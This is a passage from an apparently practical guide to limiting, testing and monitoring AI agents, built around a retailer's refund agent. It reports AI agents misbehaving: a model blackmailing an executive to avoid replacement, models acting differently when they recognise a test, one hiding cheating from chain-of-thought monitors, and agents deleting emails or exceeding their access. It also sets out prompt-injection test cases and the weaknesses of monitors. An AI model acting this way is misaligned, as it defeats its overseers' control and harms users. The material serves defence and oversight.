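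Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, limits its payroll agent with a digital credential. The human resources director issues one before each monthly run, specifying which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The hardware also holds the salaries and bank details, so the agent receives only reference codes and has no account numbers to leak.

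Payroll suits this method unusually well because a company knows in advance whom it will pay and roughly how much. The retailer can't predict next week's refunds for broken blenders, but it can still set a daily limit on total refunds.

### Agent identity

In the draft, the agent uses an employee's login. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that this kind of sharing has become common. When a refund request arrives, the payment system should be able to determine which agent sent it, what that agent may do and whom it is acting for.

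Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, propose using existing identity standards for this. One of them is OAuth 2.0, which many websites already use to let one program act on a person's account in another. With the refund agent, it could work as follows:

1. The retailer registers the agent under its own name and makes a manager responsible for it.
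2. When a customer makes a claim, the agent proves its identity to the retailer's login server with a cryptographic key.
3. The server issues a token, a digital pass that might let this agent refund up to $50 on this order within the next ten minutes.
4. The agent sends the token with its refund request. The payment system checks the token, then pays or refuses.
5. The log records the agent, the customer and the order.

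The short expiry matters because anyone who copies a token may be able to use it. NIST notes that companies often leave long-lived keys in configuration files and logs, where others can find them. Ordinary tokens tend to carry broad permissions, such as "issue refunds". An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows narrower ones, such as the single-order limit described above.

IMDA adds that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If a junior employee can refund only $30, they shouldn't be able to refund $200 by asking the agent to do it. Security specialists call an agent that lets this happen a "confused deputy".

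Permissions are much harder to set for an agent with an open-ended job. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The retailer can list the two tools its refund agent needs, but a coding agent may need a tool that nobody thought of until halfway through the task. The company then has to choose between broad access and frequent interruptions.

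The proposed project covers agents inside a company, so it would leave out a customer's own AI assistant that contacts the retailer for a refund. Payment companies are working on signed purchase permissions for such assistants. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST has published a summary of them, but its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still describes a "potential" project and invites comments. NIST has not yet produced the practical guide that the concept paper promised.

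NIST hasn't posted drafts of its security control overlays for agents either. In the meantime, the retailer can use SP 800-53, the catalogue that the overlays will adapt. Its least-privilege control, AC-6, already applies to software acting for a person.

### The most the refund agent can lose

With a few of these settings, the retailer can calculate the most the agent could lose before somebody stops it:

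maximum loss = refund cap × refunds per hour × hours to detection

The refund cap is the largest refund the agent can issue without approval. The first draft gives $200 × 30 × 4 = $24,000. If the retailer lowers the cap to $50 and checks the log every hour, the figure falls to $50 × 30 × 1 = $1,500.

| Refund cap | Refunds per hour | Hours to detection | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 30 | 4 | $24,000 |
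| $50 | 30 | 4 | $6,000 |
| $200 | 30 | 1 | $6,000 |
| $50 | 30 | 1 | $1,500 |
| $50 | 10 | 1 | $500 |

The lower cap takes more of employees' time, because they now have to approve the refund for a $60 blender. Checking the log more often takes time too. Lowering the hourly limit is probably the least burdensome change. An agent that issues 400 refunds a week averages fewer than three an hour, so a limit of ten would rarely delay an honest customer outside the holiday rush.

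These are worst cases, in which every refund is wrong and as large as possible. But they are maximums only if the payment system enforces the limits across the whole account. If the vendor runs five copies of the agent and each can issue 30 refunds an hour, the maximum is five times as high.

The potential loss is even greater on nights and weekends. If nobody checks the log between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., the improved settings allow a loss of $50 × 30 × 14 = $21,000, almost as much as the first draft did. A daily ceiling on total refunds would limit each day's loss even when no one is watching.

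The formula also leaves out any harm that isn't a refund. It gives a loss of zero for an agent that reveals a thousand customers' addresses, and for one that refuses valid claims, although the customers lose money and the retailer may be breaking consumer law.

Some harm can't be reversed with money. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited news reports that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. Denying the assistant write access to other people's bookings would have helped, but a spending cap would not.

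### Which actions need approval

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and it counts payments as irreversible. Taken literally, this would require an employee to approve all 400 refunds a week. The framework also describes a lighter option where a person approves only payments above a set amount. This is more realistic for small refunds, as long as the limits keep the maximum loss tolerable.

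Requiring approval for each refund over $50 is not enough, however, because the agent could pay a $200 claim as four refunds of $50. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies the general problem that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. The retailer should therefore have the payment system add up the refunds on each order and require approval once the total passes $50.

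Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, has different approval rules for different actions. It can read files without approval. Permission to edit them lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects.

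Other companies use similar tiers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, needs active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

### Why people approve too much

All these arrangements depend on the person reading the request. People often don't, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has been reliable. The refund agent's approver is likely to check requests less closely the more often the agent is right.

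The best experimental evidence on setting an agent's permissions comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually let through about 40% of those seven. When a model reviewed the actions instead, about 46% went through.

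A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. About 60% of the excessive actions still went through. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they left most decisions until the agent asked, and then they usually said yes. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

A trained employee with a refund policy might do better than Yan's participants, some of whom may have been happy with the extra actions. But more than a third of the actions in the experiment were excessive, while bad claims are probably much rarer in a real refund queue, which could make them easier to miss.

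Accident reports suggest similar problems outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make the effect of a command clear (some involved both). Such reports can't show how often approval works, because people rarely report accidents they prevented.

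Approvers may also have too much else to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goals while supervising the agent. The retailer's approver, for example, may be answering the phone at the same time.

Attackers can exploit this fatigue. NIST compares the tactic to a known trick in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person accepts one. A fraudster could send the retailer dozens of plausible $55 claims and wait for the approver to stop reading them.

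### Making approval more reliable

The simplest remedy is for the agent to ask for approval less often. The retailer can use software to block actions the agent should never take, so a tired employee can't approve them by mistake. Small refunds can go through without approval if the limits are tight enough. Most of the requests that still reach the approver will then need a decision.

Each request should also make the consequences clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests showing whether an action can be undone. A refund request might show the employee that this is the customer's third claim this month and that the retailer can't recover the money once it is paid. These facts should come from the order system, because an agent that has been deceived may repeat false claims in its summary. The payment system should carry out exactly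 the refund that the employee saw, with the same order number and amount.

IMDA advises companies to monitor the approvers as well, by tracking how long they take and how often they reject or change an action. An employee who approves every refund in two seconds is probably not reading the requests. But a low rejection rate could mean either that the employee is careless or that the agent makes few mistakes. The retailer could check which by occasionally adding a fake claim that breaks the refund rules and seeing whether the employee catches it.

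There is less evidence that these remedies work than that the problem exists. Yan's tests cast doubt on written rules, which had also looked like a sensible remedy. Before raising the agent's limits, the retailer should therefore measure whether a new approval screen catches more bad claims.

### Stopping the agent

Telling an agent to stop may not work. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

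The retailer therefore needs a way to stop refunds without relying on the model. It can cancel the agent's credentials or turn off the refund tool in the payment system. Closing the chat window may not be enough, because refunds already in the queue could still go through. The payment system can also turn off the tool automatically when the agent reaches its daily ceiling.

IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when the person who should approve it can't be reached. For the retailer, a claim would wait in a queue until an employee is available. Customers may have to wait until morning, so the retailer will be tempted to let the agent pay when nobody answers. That would encourage fraudsters to submit claims at night.

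Someone on every shift should have the authority to turn off the refund tool without asking a manager first. The loss calculation includes every hour until the payments stop, even if someone noticed the problem much earlier.

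## Testing an agent before deployment

The retailer has now limited its agent to refunds of $50 or less, on the signed-in customer's own orders and to the original card. Those limits cap the damage, but the agent could still reject half the honest claims or pay every dishonest one up to $50. To find out how often it makes either mistake, the retailer has to test it by sending it made-up claims in a copy of its systems, with a pretend payment account, and comparing what the agent does with what it should have done.

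### Singapore's two testing kits

Singapore has published two voluntary guides to pre-deployment testing. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (January 2026) covers chatbots, summarisers and other applications that use large language models (LLMs) mainly to produce text. IMDA focuses on five risks: made-up or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaked data, and prompts written to get round the safeguards. The developer chooses the relevant risks, sets a pass mark for each, runs the tests and analyses the results.

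In one of IMDA's examples, a tester asks a shop's chatbot about the refund policy for a television and compares the answer with the written policy. The tester then asks whether parents should be responsible for their children's crimes, and checks that the chatbot declines to answer. These tests are reasonable for software that only answers questions. IMDA deferred guidance on testing agents, and MDDI said in January that it was coming.

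Singapore launched the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability on 14 October, with contributions from more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists the kit's four steps: identifying risks, designing tests, analysing the results and logs, and then monitoring and retesting. Testers check which tools the agent used, what information it opened, what it decided along the way, whether it kept to its permissions and whether the safeguards worked, according to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026).

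The main addition to the January kit is attention to what an agent does before its final answer. At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave recent examples, including a gym-booking assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list. Another agent, handling a sale on Facebook Marketplace, gave the seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without telling the seller. Both agents could have passed a test that checked only whether the user got a place in the class or whether the buyer and seller met.

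### What the Global AI Assurance Pilot learned

Much of the practical advice behind the kits comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. They paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the firms tested the applications.

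Only three of the pilot's 17 applications used a model to run an agentic workflow. Fifteen summarised documents (an application could do several things), 12 were for an organisation's own staff, and 12 had a person checking the output. The pilot is therefore better evidence about testing chatbots and office assistants than about agents that pay out money on their own.

Testers spent so long deciding what to test that they had little time left to run the tests. Most used a few hundred test cases, though two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. The most common difficulty, which 13 of the 17 reported, was finding or creating realistic test data. Four lacked detailed records of what happened inside the application, which would be a more serious gap for an agent.

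Changi General Hospital's project shows why those records help. The hospital's application read medical reports, extracted the key facts and recommended how often to check on the patient. At first, the hospital compared the final recommendation with an expert's. Softserve, the testing firm, then added two checks. One checked the extracted facts, and the other ran those facts through the official guideline, a decision tree that ordinary software can follow. If a recommendation was wrong, the hospital could then see whether the application had misread the report or misapplied the guideline. The retailer can use the same method because most of its refund rules are also simple enough to put into code.

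CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages, was one of the more agent-like applications. It can open web pages and read screenshots. Its tester, Advai, started with public sets of attack prompts, then had people write 386 more, some in the style of real scams. IMDA reports that the tailored attacks were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate. Knowing how the application passed work from one step to the next also helped Advai refine its attacks.

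IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation chose not to see the pilot's test results. The pilot can't show how many applications failed or whether the tested ones caused fewer problems afterwards. A follow-on programme was inviting agentic applications by July 2025 (AI Verify Foundation, *AIVF Sandbox Overview*, 2025), so the evidence on agents should improve.

### Choosing the risks to test

A company can start from a long published list of risks and cross out those that don't apply, or start from the risks that would most hurt it and its customers. Two applications in the pilot used the second approach, and both were public-facing chatbots. This approach is quicker, but people tend to miss attacks they have never heard of, so the retailer would benefit from checking its own list against a published one.

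The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It lists risks rather than tests, so the retailer has to turn each entry into claims that its own agent might receive.

| OWASP risk | A test for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | A photo of a broken jug includes small text telling the agent to approve the claim |
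| Tool misuse | The payment system pays but fails to confirm it, and the agent may pay again |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A signed-in customer asks for a refund on someone else's order |
| Supply-chain weaknesses | An outside tool returns an instruction along with the delivery date |
| Memory and context poisoning | A customer says a manager has approved all future claims, then returns the next day |
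| Cascading failures | The order database marks every parcel as lost for an hour |
| Exploiting people's trust in agents | A false claim reaches the human approver in the agent's confident summary |

The other three entries are unexpected code execution, insecure communication between agents, and rogue agents, which depart from their intended purpose. The refund agent can't run code and works alone, so the retailer can skip the first two for now. Rogue behaviour is hard to write a test case for because nobody knows in advance what form it will take. The best available check is probably to read a sample of complete logs, including logs of runs that passed.

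### Six things to check

Singapore's governance framework for agents calls for tests of overall task execution, policy adherence and accurate use of tools, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's summary in its *RT AI Toolkit* (2026). An agent's permissions and its response to planted instructions also need testing. Suppose a shop accepts damage claims for 30 days, and a test customer writes that a $45 kettle arrived dented 28 days ago.

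The tester should first check the final outcome by looking at the pretend payment account, which should show one refund of $45 to the card that paid for the kettle. The agent's messages are not enough evidence, because it can write "your refund is on its way" without having sent anything. A good set of tests also includes many honest claims, because an agent that refuses every claim would pass a test that contained only fraudulent ones. Changi Airport measured the share of refused requests that its chatbot should have answered, and the retailer can do the same with refused claims.

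Next, testers should check the steps the agent took. The agent should have looked up the order before paying. If it guessed the price from the customer's message and happened to be right, the outcome is correct, but it could overpay the next customer who names a higher price. IMDA gives a similar example of an application that finds irrelevant documents and still answers correctly. Testers shouldn't insist on one sequence of steps, though, because an agent may have several sensible ways to settle a claim.

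Tests should check each tool call separately, confirming that the agent chose the right tool, used the right order number and amount, and made the call only once. They should cover faults as well as normal conditions. One useful test simulates a payment system that times out after sending the money, because a retry could pay the customer twice.

To test whether an agent obeys a company's 30-day limit on claims, the tester can submit one claim for an item delivered 30 days ago and another for 31 days ago, changing only the delivery date. The agent's answer should change between those two claims and at no other point. The tester can then play a customer who pleads, threatens a bad review or mentions a sick child over several messages. Lists of single questions don't test the agent under this kind of pressure, so IMDA recommends red teaming, in which people or another model play the customer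 and adapt to the agent's replies.

To test a permission limit, the tester should bypass the agent and send a forbidden request straight to the payment system, such as a $51 refund without approval or a payment on another customer's order. A few well-chosen attempts can settle whether the limit works if ordinary software enforces it. But if the limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, the retailer needs hundreds of trials and will still be unsure.

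To test for planted instructions, IMDA advises listing everything the application reads from outside, hiding instructions in some of it, and then making ordinary requests that lead the application to read them. The refund agent reads customers' messages and photos, and perhaps the courier's delivery notes. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The tester should also measure how often the agent completes the customer's request with and without an attack, because an agent can ignore the planted text and still drop the customer's claim.

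### How well agents have done in experiments

Customer-service agents have had unusually thorough public tests. In 2025 Barres and colleagues at Sierra, which sells such agents, published τ²-bench. A second AI model plays the customer, the agent gets a written company policy and a set of tools, and software checks the result. The benchmark covers a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. In the telecoms tasks, the customer also has to operate a phone when the agent asks, for example by turning off airplane mode. The researchers ran each task four times.

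OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed 74% of the shop tasks, 56% of the airline tasks and 34% of the telecoms tasks. In August of the same year, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 97% on telecoms. A buyer should therefore ignore older models' scores, whether high or low. The gap between GPT-4.1's three scores stays useful for longer, because it shows that a model can be good at refunds and poor at a related job.

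CRMArena-Pro, published the same year by Huang and colleagues at Salesforce, tests agents on more than 4,000 requests covering 19 kinds of sales and service work in a simulated company. The leading agents succeeded about 58% of the time when a request contained everything they needed, and about 35% of the time when they had to ask for missing details. They also almost never tried to protect confidential information unless instructed to. Such instructions helped, but the agents then did worse at their tasks. Those models are also old now, but the retailer should still test whether its agent asks for a missing order number, because real customers leave things out.

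In January 2025, NIST's US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against planted instructions in simulated office settings. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed new attacks for this agent, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time, so the 11% figure had mostly reflected the weakness of the older attacks. Repeating each attack 25 times also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

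In January 2026, NIST released draft practices for automated benchmark tests of language models, covering how to choose what to measure, run the test and report the result. It doesn't yet offer a test that a refund agent can pass or fail. Its report on statistics distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions it might have faced. The retailer cares about accuracy on the wider set, because real customers won't send exactly the claims in its test set.

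### How many trials are enough

An agent that handles 300 test claims without issuing a wrong refund could still have a true failure rate above zero, because it may have been lucky.

If the agent fails with probability p on each claim, and the claims are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for a small p gives

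p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. A 1% failure rate would mean 100 bad refunds in every 10,000.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Bad refunds in 10,000, at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 600 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

IMDA's January kit suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to discover that an agent gets the returns policy wrong, but much too small a sample to rule out a rare mistake with money.

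The kit and the pilot report both wrongly say that about 10,000 prompts would detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. That number gives only a 63% chance of seeing even one such failure, and reaching 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the claims the agent will get in use. Three hundred rewordings of ten claims are closer to ten trials than to 300. Fraudsters also choose their claims deliberately. If one trick works 2% of the time and a fraudster can try it 50 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The retailer should report attacks separately from ordinary claims and count how many attempts each attack needed.

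### Doing the same thing eight times

An agent with a high average score can still be unreliable. One that succeeds 95% of the time will complete eight independent runs in a row only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). To complete all eight 95% of the time, it would need to succeed on about 99.4% of single runs. The same arithmetic applies to a job with eight steps, each of which can go wrong. The AI Verify Foundation lists these extra points of failure among the main new risks of agents.

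However, real failures are rarely independent. In 2024 Yao and colleagues ran the original τ-bench, which also simulates a shop's customer service, and measured how often an agent completed the same task in all eight attempts. In the shop, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts and completed a little under 25% of tasks in all eight attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%. So the agent must have succeeded consistently on some tasks and failed consistently on others.

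If the agent always fails on claims about gift cards, the retailer can send those claims to an employee. If it fails on one kettle claim in 20 for no visible reason, the retailer can't make a rule like that and needs a better model, clearer instructions or a check outside the agent. The retailer can only tell these two problems apart by running each claim several times. IMDA suggests that a company with little money run the full test set once and repeat a smaller part, such as the cases that came close to failing.

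### Setting the pass mark

IMDA tells companies to choose the pass mark before they see the results, so that nobody lowers it to approve a product they favour. They can change it afterwards if they have evidence and write down the reason. IMDA doesn't set a universal pass mark, and no single number could be sensible for every agent.

For wrong payments, the retailer can work out how many trials it needs from the losses it will tolerate. It expects to pay about 20,800 refunds a year. Suppose a wrong refund costs $40 on average and the retailer will tolerate $2,000 a year in such losses. It can accept 50 wrong refunds a year, a failure rate of 50/20,800, or about 0.24%. To support that rate, it needs about 3/0.0024 = 1,250 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate over n trials rises to roughly 4.7/n, and the retailer needs nearly 2,000 trials.

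A company may also want to measure its employees' error rate. If they pay 1% of claims wrongly, an agent that pays 0.5% wrongly would be an improvement even though it misses the company's target. IMDA accepts human performance as a basis for comparison, along with similar products and the agent's previous version. The comparison is imperfect because a clerk who is tricked once usually tells the others, while an agent may fall for the same trick repeatedly.

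Refusing honest claims needs a separate pass mark, because this calculation, like the one for the maximum loss, leaves out what customers lose.

For severe or irreversible harm, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", meaning that a single test failure stops the launch. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. That would allow 80 unsafe responses to its 1,600 prompts, but a single failure on a high-stakes matter still requires an investigation.

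Even if a single leak of another customer's address during testing blocks deployment, 300 clean trials would not rule out a leak rate of one in every 100 conversations. The restriction on the order tool is better protection, and this is the main reason to set limits before testing. The retailer doesn't need thousands of trials to rule out harms that ordinary software prevents.

### Why a good score can be wrong

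Test environments are tidier than real ones. For example, simulated customers answer questions promptly and don't send blurred photos or stop replying. The scoring can be faulty too. Zhu and colleagues examined well-known agent benchmarks in 2025 and found that an agent that did nothing would score 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, because some of those tasks had no permitted solution and counted an untouched database as success. The retailer can catch such faults with little effort by running a do-nothing agent through its own tests before the real one.

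A test can also wrongly fail an agent. In November 2025, Anthropic described an airline task in which a customer wanted to change a ticket that the rules said could not be changed. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the rules did allow an upgrade, and that an upgraded ticket could be changed, so it upgraded the ticket and then changed it. The benchmark marked this as a failure because its designers hadn't anticipated the solution. A real airline might or might not want to allow this, but a company is better off discovering such a gap in its policy during a test.

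Many testers, including 14 in the pilot, use a second AI model to grade the results. Such graders are quick and can judge things like politeness, but IMDA warns that they can be inconsistent and tend to prefer longer answers. If 1,000 runs include ten wrong refunds, a grader that spots 80% of wrong refunds and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones will flag about 28 runs, of which only eight are wrong, and miss the other two wrong refunds. An employee can read the 28 flagged logs in a morning. To find the two misses, someone also has to read a random sample of the runs that the grader passed, and that sample may well not include them. The retailer shouldn't use an AI grader for amounts, dates and account numbers, since ordinary code can compare them exactly.

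The hardest fault to correct is that an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test material and real conversations, and the best models could tell them apart much better than chance, though not as well as people. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 7% of those where it stated that it was in a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the experiment didn't control what the model believed, but it is a good reason not to assume that an agent that behaves well in tests will also behave well after deployment.

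For a refund agent, the practical remedy is to remove clues that it is being tested, such as an order for "Test Customer" at 1 Example Street. The retailer can replay last year's claims with the names changed and the typing errors left in. It can also let the agent process live claims for a few weeks while employees make the actual decisions, then compare the agent's decisions with theirs. The live trial is slow and won't produce many attacks, but none of the claims are artificial.

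### What vendors publish about their own tests

Vendors often publish no test results that the retailer could use to reduce this work. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, covers 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, the developers had disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 the researchers found no information about testing by outsiders. Developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

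The Index covers only public information, so some of those developers may have tested their agents and kept the results private. A customer can ask for the results under a confidentiality agreement, along with the number of trials, the model version, the connected tools and the failure logs. A score is hard to interpret without these details. A vendor with an AIUC-1 certificate should have quarterly test results. For companies that would prefer to hire an outside testing firm, Singapore has begun accrediting them.

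### When to test again

IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change to the agent. A smaller selection is enough for a routine review. User complaints may reveal situations that the original tests left out, and the tester should add those.

The retailer should also keep some claims hidden from its developers. After they fix the agent's mistakes on a set of 1,250 claims, a clean second run on that set mainly shows that those fixes worked. The 3/n bound requires fresh claims, so updating the model also means writing new ones.

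## Monitoring agents in use and responding to incidents

In a test, the retailer knows which claims deserve a refund and can check the agent's decisions against them. Once the agent is dealing with real customers, there are no known answers to check against, and the retailer may learn of a wrong refund weeks later or not at all. The retailer needs a record of what the agent did, a way to find problems in that record, and a plan for responding to them.

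### What to record

AIUC's July response to the FSB lists what an execution record should contain. The record for a customer whose $45 kettle arrived dented could look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry for the kettle |
|---|---|
| Input and output | The customer's message and photo, and the agent's reply |
| Retrieved content | The order: one kettle, $45, delivered 28 days ago |
| Tool calls and results | A refund request for $45 on this order; the payment system replied "paid" |
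| Identity and permissions | The refund agent, with a token for up to $50 on this order |
| Automatic checks | Amount under the cap; order total under the cap; original card |
| Approvals, overrides and exceptions | None |
| Consequences | $45 reached the card two days later |

The retailer should also log the time and the versions of the model and its instructions. Otherwise it can't tell whether bad refunds started with an update.

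As many log entries as possible should come from the payment system and the order database, because the agent may record a refund it didn't send. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't have permission to edit the log.

Companies can easily forget to log requests that the payment system rejects, since no money moves. But 40 rejected refund requests in one night could be the first sign of a fraudster or a faulty update, and logging them could let the retailer investigate before one succeeds.

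Logs containing customers' names and photos are themselves a privacy risk. The retailer should limit who can read them and delete them when it no longer needs them. Cardholders often have around four months to dispute a transaction, so keeping the logs for only 30 days would be too short.

### Whether to log the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. This text looks like an ideal record of why an agent paid a claim. According to AIUC, the FSB's June draft recommended logging it as extra documentation for generative AI, tracing it in full to explain an agent's decisions, and recording it at each point where the agent decides something alone.

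AIUC objected that the stored reasoning may not show how the action came about, and noted that the same point appears in an annex to the draft. A bank that relied on this reasoning could therefore be confident in a false explanation. Storing it can also expose private data, trade secrets and legally privileged material. AIUC asked the FSB to recommend keeping execution records instead and treating any reasoning summaries as unverified.

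An experiment supports the objection. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions along with hints at the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

Anthropic later had the same problem in a real investigation. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. It first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by 9 September, after a deeper review and the discovery of a fourth incident, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The models had explained away a lot of evidence that the internet was real.

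Reading a model's reasoning can help a company notice misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared two monitors for a model that sometimes cheated on coding tasks. The monitor given the model's reasoning as well as its actions caught 95% of the cheating, and the one given only its actions caught 60%. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

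So the reasoning is worth searching for warning signs, but it isn't proof of what happened. If it contains "the customer seems to be lying, but I'll pay anyway", an employee should look at the refund, but finding nothing suspicious is little evidence that the refund was correct. Some vendors supply only a summary of the reasoning or none at all, so the retailer may not be able to search the full text.

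A bank should take the wording on logs from the FSB's final October guidance, not from the draft that AIUC was answering.

### What to watch for

AIUC recommends monitoring the sequence of an agent's actions and their consequences as well as its final output. For example, a customer might report a damaged item in each of nine orders. Each refund could pass the payment system's checks, and only someone who looked at all nine together would suspect fraud.

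For a refund agent, a few numbers are probably more useful than a complicated monitoring product. If refunds start to cluster just below $50, customers may have discovered the approval limit. If the share of refused claims doubles after an update, the agent may be turning away honest customers, a mistake that won't show up in totals of money lost. Complaints and requests to speak to a person are also worth counting, because they can reveal mistakes that look normal in the agent's own record.

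Operators can spot some warning signs without statistics. NSA (2026) gives three examples of agents acting outside their users' intent: unapproved network activity, moving sensitive data to systems where it doesn't belong, and exploiting a weakness to break into a system. NIST, NSA and CISA advise sending an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible. The refund agent needs to reach only the order database and the payment system, so any attempt to connect elsewhere should raise an alert.

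### Too many alerts

Most other warning signs are less clear, and a monitor that looks for them will raise false alarms. Suppose the vendor monitors its refund agent across many shops, and the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them bad. The monitor catches 90% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

real alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

That makes about 109 alerts a day, of which only one in 12 is real. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes more than three and a half hours, and one bad action still gets through. The monitor isn't especially inaccurate, but good actions outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on the good ones produces most of the alerts.

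The retailer alone hardly has this problem. With 400 refunds a week, the same monitor would raise about four false alarms a week, and an employee could read all 400 refunds in about 13 hours.

The vendor could raise the monitor's threshold, so that it flags only the most suspicious actions. These invented figures show the cost.

| Setting | Bad actions caught | Good actions flagged | Alerts a day | Review time | Bad actions missed |
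|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90% | 1% | 109 | 3 h 38 min | 1 |
| Medium | 70% | 0.2% | 27 | 54 min | 3 |
| Strict | 50% | 0.1% | 15 | 30 min | 5 |

A better option is to set the threshold by risk. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 actions are payments, including eight of the 10 bad ones, and the rest are lookups and messages. If the vendor uses the sensitive setting for payments and the strict one for everything else, it gets about 17 alerts from payments and 10 from the rest. That is 27 in total, the same as with the medium setting. But it now catches about seven of the eight bad payments, when the medium setting would catch five or six. (The vendor should sort actions by the harm they could do, not just by whether they move money. A message containing somebody's home address belongs in the first group.)

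Another response is to have a second AI model review the alerts. If it dismisses 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones, about 28 of the 109 alerts remain, eight of them real. An employee can review those in under an hour. These figures assume that the model handles new tricks as well as the old ones the vendor tested it on.

Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading AI developers now leave nearly all the work of watching and restraining models under test to other AI systems, because the tests produce more data than people can read (Johnson, 2026). Johnson's article, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, also reports that the US agencies caution against relying solely on AI for this work. Security experts told Johnson that combining human oversight, technical controls and AI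 works best.

The monitor also needs testing, and validating monitors is one of the agencies' ten practices. The vendor can insert known bad actions into a copy of the day's log and count how many the monitor flags. Without a test like this, the vendor can't tell whether a day without flags means that the agent behaved well or that the monitor had stopped working.

Finally, employees can read a random sample of actions that raised no alert. Sampling is a poor way to find rare mistakes. If one bad action remains among the 9,891 that the monitor passed, a sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including it. Sampling works much better for common faults that the monitor wasn't designed to find. If an update makes the agent misjudge 5% of claims, a sample of 60 claims has a 95% chance of including at least one misjudged claim.

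### When to stop the agent

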